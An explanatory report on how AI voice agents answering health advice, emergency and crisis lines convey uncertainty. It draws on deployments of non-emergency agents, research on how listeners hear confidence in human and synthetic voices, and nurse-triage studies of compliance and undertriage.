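# How AI voice agents in telephone triage, emergency dispatch and crisis lines should convey uncertainty

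## The three kinds of helpline and where AI voices now answer

A voice agent is software that holds a spoken conversation with a caller and can give advice, record information or transfer the call. During 2026 a growing number of police departments and emergency centres in the United States put voice agents on their public phone lines, mostly for routine matters such as noise complaints. People who phone for help often act within minutes on what they hear, so how sure the voice sounds can affect whether they wait for an ambulance, drive to a hospital or go back to bed.

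Such calls go to three kinds of service: health advice lines, emergency dispatch centres and crisis lines. The call-taker, who answers and questions the caller, may be a nurse, a dispatcher or someone who has trained for the job but has no clinical qualification.

### A call to each service

A father might ring NHS 111, England's urgent health advice number, because his four-year-old daughter has a fever and a new rash. A call handler, who is not a doctor or nurse, answers and reads questions from a screen, such as whether she is awake, whether she is breathing normally and whether the rash fades when pressed. The NHS Pathways software chooses each question based on the previous answers, starting with signs of immediate danger to life. The call ends in a disposition, or outcome, such as "send an ambulance", "see a doctor today" or "care for it at home". If the answers require more judgement,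 the handler brings in a clinician. On many American nurse lines, a registered nurse answers from the start and follows a written protocol for each symptom. Neither the handler nor the nurse can see the rash, the child's colour or how hard she is working to breathe.

NHS 111 received 19.9 million calls in the year to March 2026, about 54,500 a day, and answered 18.6 million of them after an average wait of 54 seconds, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). Clinicians assessed 45% of the triaged calls. Of the 17.6 million final dispositions, 43% were for primary care, such as a family doctor, 12% for an ambulance, 7% for an emergency department, 6% for a dentist and 9% for self-care.

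Undertriage means giving a caller a less urgent disposition than the case needs, such as advising rest at home when a tight chest is a heart attack. Overtriage means giving a more urgent disposition than the case needs, such as sending an ambulance when the tight chest is a strained muscle. Undertriage can kill the caller. Overtriage usually does less harm on any one call, but it occupies an ambulance that someone else may be waiting for. Both terms compare the disposition with what the case needed, so a call-taker who asked every question correctly can still undertriage. Even a low rate of undertriage can affect many people. At a hypothetical rate of one in a hundred of the 1.5 million self-care dispositions at NHS 111, about 15,000 people a year would get advice to stay at home when they needed more care.

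Emergency call-takers have less time. A woman dials 911 because her husband has fallen in the kitchen and is not responding. The call-taker asks where she is, since a crew cannot set out without a location, and then what happened, whether he is awake and whether he is breathing. Many centres use a scripted protocol, such as the Medical Priority Dispatch System, to turn the answers into a code that guides which crew goes and how fast. The call-taker stays on the line and tells her what to do until the crew arrives. Nobody in the centre can see whether the man's chest is moving, whether the front door is locked or who else is in the house.

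On a crisis line, much of the help is the conversation itself. The American line, 988, is a network of more than 200 local and state-funded centres that has taken more than 600,000 calls, texts and chats a month over the past year, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026). A call goes to the nearest centre or, if no one in the state picks up, to a national backup centre, where counsellors may know less about local services. Suppose a man calls from his parked car and says he is tired of everything. The counsellor has guidelines for assessing suicide risk, which cover thoughts of suicide, plans and access to means, but most of the conversation is unscripted. She must judge how close he is to acting without seeing him or what he has in the car. She must then decide whether talking and a plan for the night will keep him safe, or whether to send a mobile crisis team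 or the police.

### What a call-taker can be unsure of

In each of these calls, the call-taker may be unsure what is happening, what the caller means, or what to do. These uncertainties are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies.

Uncertainty about what is happening concerns the facts of the caller's situation. Even if the father describes the rash perfectly, a nurse may be unable to tell a harmless virus from meningitis. More questions help up to a point, but after that someone has to examine the child.

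A caller's words can be ambiguous. In Protocall Services' *A 988 operator, faced with a flood of calls, turns to AI* (2023), Brad Pendergraft, the crisis-line company's chief clinical officer, gives the example of a caller who hints at sometimes wishing they would never wake up, which might reflect exhaustion or suicidal thinking. A counsellor can often find out by asking, and Pendergraft considers a failure to ask a missed opportunity. On other lines, the ambiguity has more ordinary causes, such as a bad connection, a caller speaking a second language, or a word like "dizzy", which can mean that the room is spinning or that the caller nearly fainted.

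A helpline worker can know the facts and still be unsure what to do. A counsellor may know that a man in a car has pills and intends to take them, but not whether sending police would save him or end the only conversation he is willing to have. Conversely, when a caller smells gas in the house, neither the caller nor the call-taker knows whether there is a leak, but the call-taker still knows to tell the caller to get out.

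In the gas call, a call-taker who says "I'm not sure" in a wavering voice may be thinking only of the leak, while the caller hears doubt about whether to leave. The call-taker needs to sound tentative about the leak and firm about the instruction to leave, possibly in the same sentence.

### How a voice agent works

The older of the two main designs for voice agents is a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, reads that text along with the operator's instructions and produces a reply, or an action such as sending a text message or transferring the call. A speech synthesiser turns the reply into sound. Another component decides when the caller has finished speaking, which is hard when the caller is crying or has stopped to check on a patient.

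Information is lost at each join. A recogniser typically weighs several possible transcripts and passes on only the best one, so if "fifteen" scored just above "fifty", the language model may receive no sign that the two were close. Plain text also omits the caller's prosody (pitch, loudness, speed and rhythm) and any background noise. The synthesiser then receives a sentence with no measure of how well founded it is, unless the designers add one, so it can speak a guess and a certainty in the same even voice.

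The newer design uses a single speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and generates audio directly. It can respond to a sob or a slurred word and adjust its own tone to suit, but it gives the operator less control. In a chain, the operator can check the text of every reply and block a forbidden one before the caller hears it. A speech-to-speech model has no natural point for that check, although many also generate a transcript alongside the audio. The transcript will show that the agent told someone to rest at home, but not how confident the agent sounded.

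### Where AI answers in late 2026

Emergency centres have adopted AI largely to help their staff. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (March 2025) described it as a decision-support tool that centres were adopting gradually. One such system, from Motorola, transcribes and summarises every 911 call in Sumter County, Florida. It also flags phrases such as "cardiac arrest", so that a crew can leave while the call-taker is still asking questions, according to the county's 911 coordinator in the Independent Tribune's *Artificial intelligence allows 911 operators to dispatch help faster*. Seattle's fire department ran AI analysis on medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure*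 (2026).

Crisis lines have also used AI in the background, mainly to review and train counsellors. Protocall's supervisors could listen to fewer than 3% of its calls, so a counsellor's failure to ask about suicide might go unnoticed. With a $2 million federal grant, Protocall and a software company called Lyssn set out to have AI review recordings instead. Lyssn's clinicians rated 500 crisis calls on ten aspects of suicide assessment to train and test the system. As of 2023, the software did not speak to callers, and the companies were planning a randomised trial of whether its feedback improves counsellors' work. That trial would reveal little about how a caller in crisis responds to a synthetic voice.

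The agents that do speak to the public mostly answer police non-emergency numbers. In many places the same staff answer those numbers and 911, and they take emergency calls first. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office handles up to 400,000 non-emergency calls a year, and callers often waited five to ten minutes, according to Government Technology's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls*. Its voice agent, from Hyper, went live on 6 March 2026 after a year of set-up and testing. Toronto's police have adopted the same technology. The Tri-Cities area of Washington state had started using a rival product, from Aurelian, for non-emergency calls in January.

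The Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, which serves 32 agencies, started from a worse position, with non-emergency callers on hold for up to 25 minutes. It tried an agent named Ava on six lines in the spring. In *Have a non-emergency?* (Norcross, 2026), Brian Carrara, an assistant chief at Salem Fire, which runs the centre, said Ava was handling 60.7% of calls after about a month, against a target of 40%. That figure counts calls that needed no human, whether or not the caller got the right answer. Carrara also said Ava could detect anxiety in a voice and transfer a call at the sound of a gunshot. A bare transcript would include neither, so the system must use the audio in some other way, but he did not explain how or how reliably it does so.

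More launches followed from late summer:

- In August, Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts announced a phased, multilingual rollout on non-emergency calls, according to Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).
- Colorado Springs police launched an assistant from Axon, the police-equipment company, in September after testing it from April, as Smith (2026) reported in *CSPD launches AI agent on non-emergency calls*.
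- Boulder's police chose an Axon agent named Ashley in October, according to *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026).
- In November, Winter Garden, Florida, turned to AI to cut waits on its non-emergency calls, a move covered by Cleavenger (2026), in *Winter Garden police introduce AI technology to handle nonemergency calls*.
- The Salt Lake Valley centre in Utah set its launch for 4 December and invited residents to come in beforehand, try the agent and help choose its voice, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

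One of these systems, an agent in Lake County, Indiana, took more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

People sometimes call non-emergency lines about emergencies. Max Keenan, Aurelian's chief executive, told the Independent Tribune about a power cut that brought some 600 calls to one non-emergency line in two hours. One caller depended on a medical device that had stopped working, and the agent connected that person to a 911 operator. Keenan has a product to sell and chose a case that went well, but his example still shows that an agent answering calls about parking and noise is also doing triage. San Diego's agent does this too. It asks what each call is about and can move an urgent one up the queue.

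AI rarely answers 911 calls. April Heinze, vice-president for operations and standards at the National Emergency Number Association (NENA), the professional body for 911, told the Independent Tribune that someone reporting an emergency should still hear a human voice that is reassuring, competent and empathetic. Her view of what callers want draws on experience, but she offered no measurements. She does not rule AI out entirely, and described centres experimenting with it during surges, when hundreds of people report the same motorway crash or wildfire. The software can ask each caller whether they have new information or a different emergency. New Orleans similarly uses AI to screen some duplicate crash reports when no call-taker is free, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers*.

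The argument for automation is mostly about staffing. In a 2023 survey by NENA and the software company Carbyne, which drew 841 responses, 82% of centres reported being short of staff, according to the U.S. Fire Administration's *New Survey of Emergency Communications Center Personnel Offers Insight* (2023). The 2025 edition, covered by EMS1, had 1,379 respondents. Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports that 74% of them had open positions and 58% had difficulty hiring. Crisis lines are also short of staff. KFF cites a 2025 survey in which about three in four call centres reported shortages.

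Whether voice agents can fill the gap depends on how much of the work is routine. Aurelian says 64% of calls to dispatch centres are non-emergency and AI can handle 70% of those on its own, which comes to about 45% of all calls. The share is similar in Salt Lake, where 600,000 of the 850,000 calls a year are non-emergency and officials consider about 70% of those routine, or roughly half of the total. These estimates come from a vendor and from a customer about to launch. They describe what callers ask for and don't measure how often a call that seems routine involves something more serious.

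The people who work in these centres seem to accept AI for some tasks. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a poll of 740 emergency communications professionals. That figure includes centres that are only evaluating AI and covers AI of every type, so the share with a voice agent must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Respondents wanted AI to start with call transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers. Some dispatchers object even to AI answering non-emergency calls. In October the union at the Onondaga County 911 centre in New York sued to stop the county from using AI to answer some of these calls, according to *Dispatchers Union Sues Over AI Handling Some Calls* (2026).

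Health advice is also moving to AI, though the NHS plan announced in July 2026 is for an app, not a telephone voice. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the tool will direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and is expected to reach 200,000 people in its first year. Health leaders have questioned the evidence behind it.

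## How listeners hear certainty and doubt in a voice

A voice on the phone can express doubt through prosody as well as words, while an app that shows its advice as text has only words. A nurse can say "it's probably a virus" so that it sounds like a diagnosis or like a guess, and the caller uses both her words and her tone to judge how sure she is. This judgement, called heard confidence, can differ from what the nurse meant to convey.

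Listeners understand speech more easily when the speaker's words and tone convey the same degree of certainty. Xiaoming Jiang, who studies how the brain decodes tone of voice, writes that confident or doubtful wording helps the brain tell a sure voice from an unsure one sooner. When a speaker says "I'm confident" and continues in an unconfident voice, the listener's brain has to work harder to combine the words with the tone. Brain recordings can show that extra effort, but not whether the listener ends up believing the words or the tone.

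### What people take "unlikely" to mean

A word like "unlikely" leaves the listener to guess the probability. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

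Patients can misread words for probability just as badly. European guidance on medicines uses "common" for a side effect that 1% to 10% of patients get, and "rare" for one that at most 0.1% get. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, described the risk of side effects to people taking statins with either the word or the figure. Those who read that constipation was "common" estimated their own chance of it at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who saw the figure. For pancreatitis, a "rare" side effect, the averages were 18% and 2%.

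These patients read the words, and hearing them spoken might have narrowed or widened the range. Still, a father who hears that meningitis is "unlikely" could take that to mean one chance in five or one in a thousand, which could decide whether he drives to hospital or goes to bed. A number would be clearer, but a call-taker seldom has a reliable one.

### What certainty sounds like

Researchers used to study confident voices by asking actors to sound sure or unsure and then measuring the recordings. Actors may reproduce a stereotype, however, and when they raise their pitch they tend to change their volume and speed too, so it is hard to tell which change listeners respond to. Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021), in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, avoided actors altogether. In four studies with 115 listeners, they altered speech at random and worked out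 from people's choices what certainty sounds like. The method, reverse correlation, had four steps:

1. A man and a woman recorded ten nonsense words, such as "bazin" and "vizou", which had no meaning to influence the listener. The researchers flattened the pitch and gave every word the same loudness and length, about half a second.
2. Software changed the pitch, loudness and speed at random at several points within each word.
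3. Twenty French speakers heard 880 pairs of these altered words. Both words in a pair were the same and came from the same speaker, so only the prosody differed. In one session listeners picked the voice that sounded more certain. In another, a week apart, they picked the one that seemed to be lying.
4. For each listener, the researchers averaged the pitch, loudness and duration of the chosen words at each moment and compared them with the averages for the rejected words.

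The last step works because the changes were random. If a listener ignores how loudly a word starts, loud and quiet starts will appear about equally often among the chosen and rejected words, and the difference will be near zero. Any larger difference shows what the listener was using, even if the listener could not have described it.

Voices sounded certain when the pitch fell towards the end of the word, when the word started loudly and when it was spoken quickly. Keeping pitch and speed steady also made them sound more certain. Voices with the opposite features, such as rising pitch or a soft start, sounded doubtful. Listeners responded to where in the word the emphasis fell, but average loudness made no reliable difference. Neither did average pitch, so a deep voice did not sound surer than a high one.

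Almost the same vocal pattern sounded both certain and honest. When listeners judged the same pair in both sessions, they treated the same voice as the reliable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is not far below how consistent they were on a single question. When the researchers repeated a pair within a session without telling listeners, they gave the same answer only 70% of the time for certainty and 66% for honesty.

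Goupil and colleagues suspect that listeners base both judgements on signs of mental effort. Someone who is searching for an answer, or inventing one, tends to speak more slowly and less evenly. On this view, a doubtful tone arises involuntarily, although a speaker can also fake it.

### When doubt sounds like dishonesty

If the two patterns are so alike, a voice agent designed to sound unsure may also sound dishonest. Listeners in the first study had to call one voice in each pair a liar, which might exaggerate the danger. In the next study, Goupil and colleagues gave new listeners some context and let them rate each voice on a scale.

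One group of 20 listeners believed they were hearing people answer questions of varying difficulty, and rated how certain each speaker was. Seventeen rated the certain-sounding speakers as more certain, and nobody did the reverse. Another 20 believed they were hearing poker players who might be bluffing. Eight thought the doubtful-sounding speakers were lying. Seven thought the confident-sounding speakers were lying, presumably because a good bluffer sounds sure, and five heard no clear difference.

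The effect of a doubtful tone on trust therefore seems to depend on the motives that listeners suspect. A caller who thinks the service is trying to help may hear only that the speaker is unsure. A caller who believes the agent is there to save money on ambulances is closer to the poker group, and could distrust "you can stay at home" whether it sounds hesitant or firm. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was judging advice, but it suggests that no single tone will reassure a suspicious caller.

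The researchers also asked people to describe how a speaker who is certain sounds. Most of the answers showed no consensus, and the clearest point of agreement, that people who are certain have lower voices, did not match what had swayed listeners in the first study. To learn how its agent comes across, an emergency centre should therefore play recordings to people and ask how sure the speaker seems, rather than ask them what a confident voice should sound like.

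Groups of 22 English and 21 Spanish speakers who had no exposure to French rated the voices much as the French listeners had, as did twelve more people whose languages included Russian, Japanese and Mandarin. Twelve people are too few to settle the matter for tonal languages, where pitch also distinguishes one word from another. The researchers also didn't test speakers of dialects in which ordinary statements often rise at the end. Callers who speak one of those dialects may not hear a rising pitch as doubt at all.

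In a memory test, 40 of the French listeners heard six nonsense words and then had to pick out which of three words on a screen had been among them. They recognised words spoken in the doubtful or lying tone slightly better, and answered a little faster, although nobody had mentioned tone of voice. A doubtful tone seems to attract listeners' attention. If the effect extends to real sentences, such a tone would not make a caller miss an instruction, and the caller might even remember it better while being less inclined to follow it.

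### How a confident voice persuades

Listeners may hear confidence in a voice without acting on it. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked people to read the same favourable review of a television aloud twice, once normally and once to persuade a listener to buy it. People who heard a persuasive reading rated the speaker as more confident, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 5.2 for the normal reading, and liked the television slightly more.

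In their last experiment, 1,313 people heard someone recommend one of two short tasks, then picked the one they wanted to do. Of those who heard the ordinary reading, 76% picked the recommended task, compared with 81% of those who heard the persuasive one. Listeners could tell when a speaker was trying to persuade them, yet they found the speaker more sincere in those readings. The experiment used only two speakers, chosen for how they changed their volume, so the five-point gap may not be typical. Listeners also faced no consequences for choosing badly.

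Speaking louder and varying the volume more persuaded listeners in the earlier experiments. Speed and falling pitch, which mattered to Goupil's listeners, had no detectable effect. Van Zant and Berger suggest that emphasis matters when people are weighing someone's opinion of a product, and that quick speech, few pauses and falling pitch may matter more when the listener needs a correct answer. Medical advice is closer to the second case. Even there, a confident tone may not always help. Vaughan-Johnston et al. (2024), in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion*, found that falling pitch made speakers more persuasive only under some conditions.

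One of the television experiments offers a hint about how listeners judge confidence when a speaker's words and tone conflict. Some speakers began by admitting that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the set. The admission lowered ratings of how confident they sounded by about 0.7 points, while a persuasive tone raised them by about 0.3, with or without the admission. The tone therefore offset only part of the drop. Admitting a motive is different from hedging, though, and researchers have studied hedged advice from language models mostly in writing.

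Listeners make these judgements quickly. In *On How Vocal Cues Impact Dynamic Credibility Judgments*, Peng, Wang and Jiang (2025) tracked the mouse movements of 52 people as they decided whether a speaker was credible. When the voice seemed more confident, listeners judged the speaker credible more often and moved the mouse to their answer faster and more directly. A caller may likewise decide how far to trust advice before hearing a qualification at the end of the sentence.

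### What "um" does to a speaker's credibility

Fillers and corrections make a speaker seem less knowledgeable. *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025) reports two experiments by Can Avcı and colleagues with Turkish speakers. In the first, 42 people watched clips of others giving directions, and rated those who hesitated or corrected themselves as knowing the route less well. Natural clips differ in many ways, so for the second experiment an actress recorded fluent and stumbling versions of scripted directions. A new group of 43 people again gave the stumbling versions lower ratings, and her hand gestures made no difference.

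A correction can be a sign of care, but these results suggest that a call-taker who says "turn him on his left, sorry, his right side" will sound less competent, even though she has just prevented a mistake. The clips were only two or three sentences long, and in a longer call she would have time to recover.

### What changes when the voice is synthetic

Chen, Pell and Jiang (2025), in *Does Speech Prosody Shape Social Perception Equally for AI and Human Voices*, found that listeners respond to the tone of a machine's voice. Eight people recorded ten factual statements, once in a confident tone and once in a doubtful one, and a voice-cloning system produced matching versions, making 320 clips in all. Forty native Chinese speakers then rated every clip on 16 scales, including how confident, humanlike and trustworthy the speaker sounded.

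Listeners rated the human voices as more trustworthy overall than the cloned ones. They also trusted a voice more when it sounded more confident, and this link was about equally strong for both kinds of voice. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived confidence went with a rise in trust of about 1.0 points on the seven-point scale for human voices and 1.1 for cloned ones. For most of the social scales, such as friendliness, the link with perceived confidence was clearly stronger for the cloned voices.

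These figures don't prove that making a clone sound more confident would raise trust by a full point. The analysis compared each listener's trust rating with the same listener's confidence rating, and someone who simply liked a voice could have rated it higher on both. The results also may not generalize, because the listeners were university students wearing headphones and all the clones came from one company's system.

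A synthetic voice can sound sure without a deliberately confident tone. Philip Fine, describing research by Jiang and Marc Pell at McGill University, reports that listeners found both neutral and confident voices believable, and rated only doubtful ones lower. Speech synthesisers produce a roughly neutral voice by default. They read a statement at a steady pace, lower the pitch at the end and never pause to search for a word, and listeners take all of these as signs of certainty. When a chained voice agent says "it could be your heart, but it's probably a pulled muscle", the words therefore express doubt, but the voice may sound as certain as if it were stating a simple fact.

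Adding a voice can make information seem more accurate. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to what looked like a chatbot. The answers were prewritten and covered health, medicines, careers, travel and cooking. Half the participants only read them, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice speak them. Those who heard the voice rated the same answers as more accurate.

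However, the voice did not change how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be or whether they intended to check the answer elsewhere. The effect was also smaller for answers about medicines than for answers about health in general. Synthetic voices have become more lifelike since 2024, which could strengthen the effect, or weaken it if people have grown used to them. Callers also have no text to compare with what they hear. Cohn and colleagues recommend using a voice only when the model is likely to be right and, where that isn't possible, adding signs of uncertainty to the speech.

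Some newer AI voices already contain such signs, though not to convey uncertainty. In TechRadar's *I spent 20 minutes counting everything I hate about ChatGPT's new voice*, Becca Caddy counted more than 100 fillers and conversational noises in about 20 minutes. One voice produced 20 "hmms" in five minutes, and the pitch often rose at the end of sentences. Many of the noises, such as "yeah, totally", express agreement rather than doubt. But "uh", misplaced pauses and rising endings are among the cues that make human speakers seem unsure.

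Designers add fillers such as "umm" to make conversation feel natural or to cover the silence while a slow system prepares its reply, neither of which depends on how reliable the answer is. If an agent says "umm, yes, you should call an ambulance", the caller may hear reluctance even when the advice is well founded. A poorly founded answer spoken fluently is also misleading, because it sounds certain. *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023), a survey, describes a trade-off between naturalness and safety, and notes that dialogue systems may express confidence while getting the facts wrong. It also suggests that fillers could be useful if designers used them to signal real uncertainty. On an emergency line, the agent would then need to hesitate more when it is more likely to be wrong, but keep its voice firm when telling someone what to do.

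### Frightened callers and poor phone lines

Most of this evidence comes from calm people listening to short clips. The French listeners judged single words, and the Chinese listeners judged single sentences. A triage call lasts for minutes, long enough for a caller to learn how the call-taker normally speaks and to notice a change. The studies of vocal confidence are also less independent than readers might assume from the number of papers, because Jiang worked on the brain recordings, the cloned voices and the mouse-tracking study.

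None of the listening experiments described here deliberately frightened people or played them speech over a phone line. Fear could make callers miss fine differences in tone, or make them search the voice for any hint of bad news. The closest evidence is about motivation to understand a message, and a caller with a sick child is highly motivated. In an experiment that Goupil and colleagues cite, this motivation changed how listeners used tone to judge what the speaker said, but not how they perceived the tone.

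The phone may distort these cues. A traditional line carries sound between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, which cuts off the lowest part of the voice. Listeners can reconstruct pitch from the higher frequencies, so they can probably still hear whether a phrase rises or falls at the end. Loudness is more easily distorted, because many phones and networks adjust the volume automatically and may flatten the strong start that makes a word sound certain. Dropouts and delays can also add unintended pauses, and a caller may mistake a two-second lag before "yes, that's safe" for hesitation.

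## Nurse triage lines: giving advice without a diagnosis

A nurse on an advice line has to tell callers what to do, usually without knowing what is wrong. She decides whether someone needs to examine the patient, and how soon. Some uncertainty therefore remains when the call ends, and the caller may not know about it.

### Where doubt enters the call

RICE, a Dutch scale for rating call-takers, divides a triage call into four parts: the reason for calling, information gathering, the conclusion and an evaluation at the end. Uncertainty can arise in any of these parts.

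Callers often begin with their own explanation for their symptoms. *Under-triage in telephone consultation is related to non-normative symptom description* (Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod, 2017) describes a man with a gallstone who rang Copenhagen's medical helpline with severe abdominal pain and suggested that he was constipated or had eaten too much.

The nurse then asks questions, usually prompted by software. Sweden's system suggests key questions for each symptom and treats a severe one, such as chest pain, as an emergency until the answers rule that out. But according to *A comparison of calls subjected to a malpractice claim versus ‘normal calls’* (Ernesäter, Engström and colleagues, 2014), nurses who know the software well can pick the entry that fits what they already believe, using it to confirm a hunch instead of ruling out something worse. The disposition on the screen then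 looks better founded than it is.

At the end of the call, the nurse chooses how much of her doubt to share with the caller. An elderly woman rang the Copenhagen line with severe abdominal pain, which she compared to kidney stones she had once had, and her breathing was audibly affected. The call-taker advised two paracetamol and a rest, adding that "it is probably just a stomach infection". The call-taker expressed some doubt with "probably" but dismissed it with "just". The woman later rang for an ambulance, and the emergency service triaged her as a case of chest pain.

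In the evaluation, the nurse should check that the caller has understood the advice and knows what to do if things change. The Swedish nurses in the recordings that Ernesäter and colleagues analysed rarely checked understanding. Questions about it made up less than 0.5% of what they said.

### How often callers follow the advice

*Patient compliance with telephone triage recommendations* (Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher, 2012) pooled 13 studies of nurse lines and found that 62% of callers followed the advice. Callers were least likely to follow advice to see a family doctor. An overview of systematic reviews, *The quality, safety and governance of telephone triage and advice services*, cites median compliance rates of 77% for self-care, 75% for urgent care and 66% for seeing a doctor. Part of the difference is probably practical, since a caller can rest at home without an appointment.

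Most such studies cover a few hundred or a few thousand callers. In *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (2021), Lewis, Stone and colleagues linked 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber, from 2013 to 2017, to hospital records for the following 48 hours. When NHS 111 advised going to an emergency department, 69% of callers went. When it advised self-care, 18% went anyway, as did 8.5% of those it directed to primary or community care.

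The self-care figure requires caution because the category includes people who hung up before getting any advice. Half of the self-care callers who went to hospital arrived within about an hour of the call, which left little time for them to try the advice or for the illness to get worse. Many had therefore presumably decided to go by the end of the call.

At another service, patients were less likely to follow advice to go to an emergency department. *Evaluation of the performance of telephone triage service* (2025) reports that about 71% of patients followed the advice overall, but only about half of those directed to an emergency department went. The two services may differ in whom they send there and in which visits researchers could trace, so the gap may be weak evidence of a difference between the callers themselves.

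Ignoring the advice was often sensible. In Lewis's NHS 111 data, hospitals admitted 37% of callers who went to an emergency department after being advised to use self-care or primary care, compared with 16% of those who had been told to go. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the first group is a small and probably sicker part of everyone who got low-urgency advice, and family doctors may have referred some of them to the emergency department. Even so, hospitals admitted 106,207 callers from that first group. If call-takers had sounded surer, some of these callers might have stayed at home, and this would have been recorded as better adherence.

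### What the nurse's manner adds

These hospital records don't include the nurse's words or tone, so they can't show how her manner affects what callers do. The closest evidence from Lewis and colleagues is that callers seemed slightly more likely to follow self-care advice from a clinician than from a call handler without clinical training, perhaps because they trusted the clinician's judgement more. But clinicians also tend to get the more complicated calls.

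A University of Alberta team interviewed 312 people who had used Alberta's nurse line (Medical Xpress, 2012). Callers were much more likely to follow the nurse's self-care advice if she had stressed its importance and they agreed with it. Callers who were more satisfied with the conversation were nearly four times as likely to follow it, and satisfaction depended partly on the nurse's clarity and demeanour, according to the University of Alberta's *Health helplines a good call* (2012).

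This is some of the only evidence from real calls that firmness affects behaviour, and it is weak. The callers described the nurse afterwards, when they knew how things had turned out. Someone who followed the advice and recovered may well remember her as firmer and more pleasant than she was. Nurses may also stress their advice most when the case is clear, and callers could then be responding to that clarity. To separate these effects from the effect of firmness, researchers would have to randomly assign nurses to speak more or less firmly.

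The calls do at least change some people's plans. For *Medical telephone triage and patient behaviour*, researchers asked 834 callers, before they received any advice, what they planned to do, and interviewed about 90% of them a week later. 61% had planned something other than what the service then advised, yet 56% followed the advice. Even if all of the other 39% followed it, at least 17% of callers, or about one in six, must have changed their plans.

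The main reasons callers in that study didn't follow the advice were that they misremembered it or that the problem came to seem more or less serious. Purc-Stephenson and Thrasher also found that some callers reported hearing a different disposition from the one the nurse had given. Their review doesn't establish whether the nurse explained it badly or the caller misunderstood. A call-taker can therefore get the tone right and still fail because the caller leaves with the wrong instruction.

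### Calls that ended in harm

Ernesäter and colleagues compared 26 calls to Sweden's national nurse line that had led to malpractice claims with 26 ordinary calls, matched on the patient's age, sex and main symptom. In the full set of 33 claims from 2003 to 2010, 13 patients died and 12 went into intensive care. The researchers sorted everything the nurses and callers said into categories and measured each category's share of the talk.

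| Type of remark | Malpractice calls | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse asks an open medical question | 2.6% | 9.6% |
| Nurse encourages the caller ("mm", "go on") | 15.9% | 28.8% |
| Nurse agrees with the caller | 15.6% | 2.4% |
| Nurse reassures the caller | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Caller gives medical information | 38.9% | 54.9% |

The first four rows are shares of what the nurse said, and the last is a share of what the caller said. All the differences except the one for reassurance passed the strict statistical threshold that the researchers set because they were testing so many categories.

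In the malpractice calls, the nurses gathered less information and agreed with callers more often than in the ordinary calls. When a caller suggested a harmless explanation, a typical reply was "You're probably right; there's nothing to worry about", which gave the caller's guess a professional's authority. Time pressure doesn't seem to explain the missing questions, since the ordinary calls averaged 5 minutes 30 seconds and the malpractice calls 5 minutes 50.

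There are reasons to discount these differences somewhat. Managers at the call centres picked the ordinary calls, and may have picked good ones. One researcher did all the main coding, and she had already analysed the malpractice calls for an earlier study, so she presumably recognised them. Causation could also run the other way, because a patient who makes a heart attack sound like indigestion is likely to get fewer questions and more agreement from any nurse.

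The Danish study looked for undertriage instead of complaints. Gamst-Jensen, Lippert and Egerod searched for callers who got no visit, appointment or hospital admission from the Copenhagen helpline, but rang the emergency number within two hours and went into hospital by ambulance. After exclusions, they found 327 among 937,056 calls in 2014, or about one in 2,900. Only around 40% of calls ended in self-care or a referral to the caller's own doctor, so the rate among those calls was closer to one in 1,150.

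The researchers then studied 31 recordings of calls about 19 patients. Some call-takers gave advice that was unclear or too complicated to act on. Others played down the problem or let the call end without agreeing a plan. One told a caller not to ring back in ten minutes claiming a temperature of 40°C, because nobody would believe it. Yet 21 of the 31 calls reached an acceptable score on the RICE scale. The researchers attributed part of the problem to atypical symptoms, which would explain why digestive complaints were the largest group. The recordings can illustrate how undertriage happens, but without ordinary calls for comparison they can't show which habits make it more likely.

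The two-hour limit also leaves out callers who were reassured enough to wait longer. If the woman with the "stomach infection" had believed the call-taker and waited until morning, the study would not have counted her. The paper acknowledges that the study missed people who rang later, reached hospital through their own doctor, or died.

### How worried the caller is

Callers know things that the on-screen questions don't cover, such as how this fever compares with the child's last one. How worried they are may reflect some of this knowledge. For 17 days in early 2017, Copenhagen's helpline asked callers in the queue to rate their worry from 1 to 5. Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues followed 11,338 of them through national registers for *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (2020). Overall, about 5% began a hospital stay of at least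 a day within 48 hours of the call, compared with 11% of those who had answered "5".

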